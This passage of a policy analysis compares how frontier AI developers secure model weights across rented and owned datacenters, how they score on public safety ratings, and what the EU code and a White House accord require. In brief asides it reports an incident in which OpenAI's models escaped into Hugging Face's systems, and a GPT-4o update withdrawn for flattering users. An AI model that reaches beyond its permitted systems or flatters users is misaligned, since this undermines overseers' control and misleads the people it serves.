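Anthropic is now moving into buildings designed for it. Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of custom-built datacenters in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a cloud company, and expected them to open during 2026. Ownership and operation vary by site. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own the buildings at another group of American sites and rent them to Anthropic. San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* describes plans for Anthropic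 to lease and operate sites, possibly with financial support from Google. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic will in some cases buy the chips for dedicated datacenters that others operate.

Each arrangement shifts responsibility for some layers from the provider to Anthropic. Anthropic added its October roadmap goals on datacenter physical security and platform security because both matter more as its own sites and bare-metal deployments grow. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the roadmap's security improvements by July 1, 2027. Some of the Fluidstack sites will have been running for months by then if they open on schedule. They presumably have guards and locks from the start, but stronger measures may not be in place until after the weights are there. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic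 is pushing its partners to speed up $530 billion of leasing deals, because every server it connects sooner could be very profitable.

Anthropic's experiments with isolated environments have made it somewhat more optimistic about them than it was in May. By October it had listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. It now plans to run some models for inference (answering requests) in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference is easier to isolate than research because requests and answers can pass through a narrow channel, while researchers constantly need new code and data.

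The SpaceX contract raises the most serious question of trust, because SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. SpaceX's filing for its share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, with a lower price in May and June 2026. That comes to about $44 billion at the full rate. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to $4 billion.

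The passage Willison quotes covers price, duration and notice, but not security. It leaves open who guards the machines, who holds the encryption keys, whether SpaceX's staff can enter alone, and how Anthropic would erase its data on leaving. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, but they have sold computing to competitors for many years and would lose a far larger business if customers stopped trusting them. SpaceX has less of a record, but it stands to lose about $15 billion a year, which gives it a good reason not to misuse its access. Anthropic could also reduce the risk by keeping its most capable models elsewhere.

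The 90-day notice period is a more ordinary danger. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A lab that has to move its weights that quickly is also more likely to make security mistakes, such as leaving a copy behind.

### OpenAI's many suppliers

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. That month OpenAI announced Stargate, a datacenter venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others, whose first large site is in Abilene, Texas. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon but remained a very large customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Other companies help to finance, build and run OpenAI's own sites, as they do Anthropic's.

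Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has licensed its weights to one of the companies that host them, Microsoft, so it has little reason to hide them from Microsoft. Its main worry there is that a third party will steal Microsoft's copy. OpenAI has the same reasons as Anthropic to keep Oracle and Amazon from accessing the weights on their computers. Each new supplier makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft but adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

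### What a tenant gets

A young lab has strong reasons to rent computers. A big provider can spread the cost of guards, custom hardware and 24-hour monitoring over thousands of customers, and RAND advises organizations at the lowest security level to use existing security products instead of inventing their own. Even with a few hundred security staff, Anthropic could not guard dozens of datacenters around the world. Renting probably gets a lab through SL2 and partway to SL3 much faster than building its own datacenters would.

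But a large security department doesn't guarantee good security. Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative only after a serious break-in, and RAND names Google and Microsoft among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Good security at the data center also doesn't protect the parts of the system that the lab is still responsible for. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at the startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software but did not reach model weights.

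A lab that rents computers depends more on their owner when it has to defend against stronger attackers. At SL4 and above, it needs security features in the chips, the network equipment and the building itself, and it has to ask the owner for them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware takes years to develop and that a lab can't influence the design afterwards. A customer that spends tens of billions of dollars has bargaining power, but it may want to use that power to get more chips sooner.

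Owning the site would protect a lab's model weights only if the lab hired people who could run it securely. The sensible course is to rent computers for most work and build a few very secure sites for the most dangerous models. Anthropic's experiments are roughly in line with this approach.

### Google DeepMind's advantage on paper

Google DeepMind should find it easiest of the five to secure its model weights, because Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own datacenters and employs the people who secure both. If DeepMind's engineers want the next chip to protect weights better, they can ask colleagues instead of a supplier.

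This advantage hardly shows in DeepMind's stated security levels. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic's ASL-3 is more ambitious for weapons, since many of the attackers it is meant to stop fall under RAND's SL3.

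DeepMind presents its levels as minimums for the whole industry, however, and a company with excellent security may still recommend a standard that others can meet, so Gemini's actual protection could be well above SL2. Google's structure also has a drawback that the levels don't reflect. An Amazon technician trying to steal Claude's weights would have to get past two companies' controls, at least where Anthropic holds the keys, while at Google one company writes all the rules, employs all the staff and checks its own work.

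## What outside comparisons show

The two most detailed public ratings of AI safety place Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon below OpenAI and Anthropic, the opposite of what would be expected if access to a large corporation made AI development safer. But both ratings depend mostly on what companies publish, which includes little information about the security departments where a corporation's advantage is probably greatest.

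### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and whether they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. The institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, where a B is worth 3.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

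| | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |

The other four were Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The institute chose companies mainly because they had built some of the most capable models, which it judged partly by a public leaderboard. It did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, so Google DeepMind is the only one of the three corporate developers with a grade.

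Across all nine companies, corporate form explains very little. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to large companies and average 1.40. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are mainly AI developers and average 1.32. xAI could go in either group because it began as a standalone lab and now belongs to SpaceX. Adding it to either group lowers that group's average to 1.21, below the other's.

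OpenAI scores only 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind. DeepMind would match it if its governance grade rose from C- to about B+. According to the index, it is unclear which body inside Google can halt a deployment independently of the executives. If Google has such a body and hasn't said so, the grade is too low. But a B+ would be higher than Anthropic's governance grade, so this omission alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

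The reviewers could weigh the indicators in each domain as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by more than the gap between the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. That outlook probably lowers all the companies' grades more than it changes their ranking, though it may help a company like Anthropic that talks about catastrophe in similar terms. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers who release their weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Amazon could make the same objection about Ergo if the institute ever graded it.

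### What companies said about their teams

The institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. In one question, the institute asked for the number of full-time equivalent technical staff in each team that works mainly on technical safety research. It told companies to count each person once, by primary team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Honest answers would have given better staff figures than any now available for these companies.

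Only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

OpenAI replied that it had multiple teams under Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and listed eight "subteams and projects". The list has separate entries for Preparedness and for dangerous-capability evaluations, which were Preparedness's main job, so the number of entries is not a reliable count of teams. The answer was soon out of date, because Heidecke announced his departure in July, the month the institute published the index. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards, "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. The published survey contains no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

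The companies presumably know these numbers, but a published total that falls after a reorganization can look like a cut.

Other answers are hard to compare for different reasons:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far have you implemented your safety framework? | In progress | Substantially | Fully |
| Do you have a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial? | Yes, published | Yes, internal | No answer shown |
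| Did you release the same version of the model that you last tested? | Unclear | Yes | No, after minor fine-tuning |

Google DeepMind gave the most confident answer about its framework, but the reviewers gave that framework the lowest grade of the three. The answer and the grade can both be right, because a framework with few firm commitments is easier to carry out in full.

The survey prints Google DeepMind's reply about model versions, which mentions Gemini 3.1 Pro, under both its name and OpenAI's. This appears to be an editing error, and it leaves OpenAI's answer unclear.

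Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligent AI. This is compatible with the company's survey answer about its AGI plan, because superintelligent AI is a harder problem, but someone who read only the survey would be more reassured than Hubinger is.

Z.ai ticked all five boxes on emergency response, including those for a live drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. OpenAI answered in prose, describing a real case in which it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's answer is better evidence that its procedure works, although a count of ticked boxes would put Z.ai first.

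### Ratings of safety frameworks

The other comparison does include Microsoft and Amazon. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent for meeting it to the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

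| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| Analyzing risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 16% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% | 21% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that matched the best of the other eleven on every criterion would score only 54 percent.

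Microsoft does best where one would expect an established corporation to. It has the highest score of the twelve for making executives in specified roles responsible for risks (75 percent) and for internal audit (50 percent). On internal audit, Anthropic scored 25 percent, Google DeepMind 10 percent, and OpenAI and Amazon zero. Microsoft already had auditors for the rest of its business, and its framework places frontier AI under the same procedures. This is the clearest sign in either rating that a frontier program benefits from being part of an older company. It is a modest one, because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Amazon almost certainly has internal auditors too, but it scored zero because its framework doesn't mention them.

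The standalone labs make up for this with bodies they created for the purpose. OpenAI scored 90 percent for both its Safety Advisory Group and its oversight by a board committee. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties include ensuring the scaling policy has enough resources. None of the other eleven companies described a comparable position in detail.

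The scores are already somewhat old. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute criticized version 3.0 for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause, so a new score might be lower. A new score for Microsoft might be higher, since its February 2026 update covers more risks.

The two ratings are also not fully independent. The institute's own panel did the grading, but it took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the ratings' agreement on Anthropic and OpenAI is a little less impressive. The ratings differ on Meta. Its framework scores 21 percent, just ahead of Google DeepMind's, but Meta is well behind Google DeepMind in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their narrower focus. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the index also gives credit for research and for documents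 about particular models.

### Openness and safety

A company can get a low grade because its practices are poor or because it doesn't disclose good ones, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell which. It did not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This omission matters a great deal here because Google's structure ought to help most with protecting weights.

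Suppose a corporation has 40 safety measures and publishes 15 of them, while a lab has 30 and publishes them all. A rating based on published measures would give the lab twice the corporation's score, although the corporation has a third more measures.

Large companies may well have stronger reasons to say little. California can fine frontier developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, so every definite commitment carries a legal risk. The fine is trivial for Google or Microsoft, but plaintiffs could use a documented violation in other lawsuits, and a company with many businesses has more to lose from those. Its lawyers are likely to prefer "may" to "will". This is a guess about motive, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording than Meta did.

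Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. The index now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. This is good advice, but a company that left the question blank would have been less likely to receive it.

Leaving out the information-sharing grades hardly affects the ranking. Based on the letter grades, Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by about 0.6 points with or without that domain. But the problem remains, because the panel also judged the other five domains largely on published evidence.

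Openness still deserves some credit as a safety practice. Oliver Habryka could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise to protect Claude's weights only because Anthropic had published the promise. A company with a vaguer policy would have avoided that criticism without protecting its weights any better.

### Too few companies to isolate corporate form

The two standalone labs rank first and second among the five companies in the framework table. If corporate form made no difference and the order were random, they would take the top two places one time in ten.

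Adding the other seven companies makes the pattern weaker. If xAI counts as a lab, the five labs average 20 percent and the seven companies with other large businesses average 18 percent. But the median lab scores 16 percent, below the median corporation's 18 percent. The labs' higher average comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the other three (xAI, Magic and Cohere) score between 8 and 16 percent.

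Anthropic and OpenAI also share much more than their corporate form. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies began with a stated mission to make advanced AI safe or beneficial, and each has a body above its executives that is supposed to protect that mission. Both earn nearly all their money from AI models, so a serious accident would threaten the whole company. Any of these traits could explain why they wrote more detailed frameworks. No corporation in either rating shares all of them, so even careful grading can't separate their effects from the effect of corporate form.

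Comparing one company before and after a change in its structure would remove some of these differences. xAI is one such case, and it reflects poorly on corporate parents. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions of the index. But xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. SpaceX also had no chatbot oversight department that could have helped.

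Google's transfer of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs would be a better test, because the company, the staff and the models stayed largely the same. Google could compare how many serious problems the team found in Gemini in the year before and the year after the move, and how long before release it found them. Outsiders would need Google's help to do this.

### Rules on resources

All five companies have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits each signatory to deciding who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks. The signatory's management must then oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to those people, including staff, money, computing power and access to information.

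The Code lists almost everything a fair comparison would need, but it doesn't define "appropriate", set a minimum or require companies to publish the amounts. It covers only severe risks from the most capable models, so a staff count based on it would leave out most ordinary product safety. Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which could ask all five for the same figures: full-time-equivalent staff (with an estimated share of time for shared staff) and computing power. The AI Office could publish totals or ranges even if it kept the answers confidential.

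The American agreement is more specific about people but covers fewer of the five companies. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page document had no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had a D+ in the index, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

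The dates came on December 3, after the signatories met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each signatory is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
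| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary. They don't say how large the team must be, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet that deadline by pointing to teams they already have. They also leave unclear where in a large company the team must sit. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI as a signatory, while the White House names its owner, SpaceX. Google signed as a whole company, so its team could be in DeepMind, global affairs or the central security department.

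As of December 6, the White House had announced a deadline for the control standards but not their contents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one aim of the controls, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover an incident like the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, but it does not clearly cover a user asking for help with a biological weapon. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also seems to mean that each company can write its own, so the six sets may be hard to compare.

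The timetable is also awkward because the board committees are to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline. Some directors may therefore judge standards that are only days old, without an auditor's report. More formal rules could follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) says the task force has 120 days, or until about the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

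At little extra cost, auditors with access to staff lists and calendars could also answer the survey question for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no number. They could interview a sample of shared staff about how they divide their time. If all the auditors used the same definitions, Google's figure would be comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's for the first time. Microsoft and Amazon would have to volunteer to be included.
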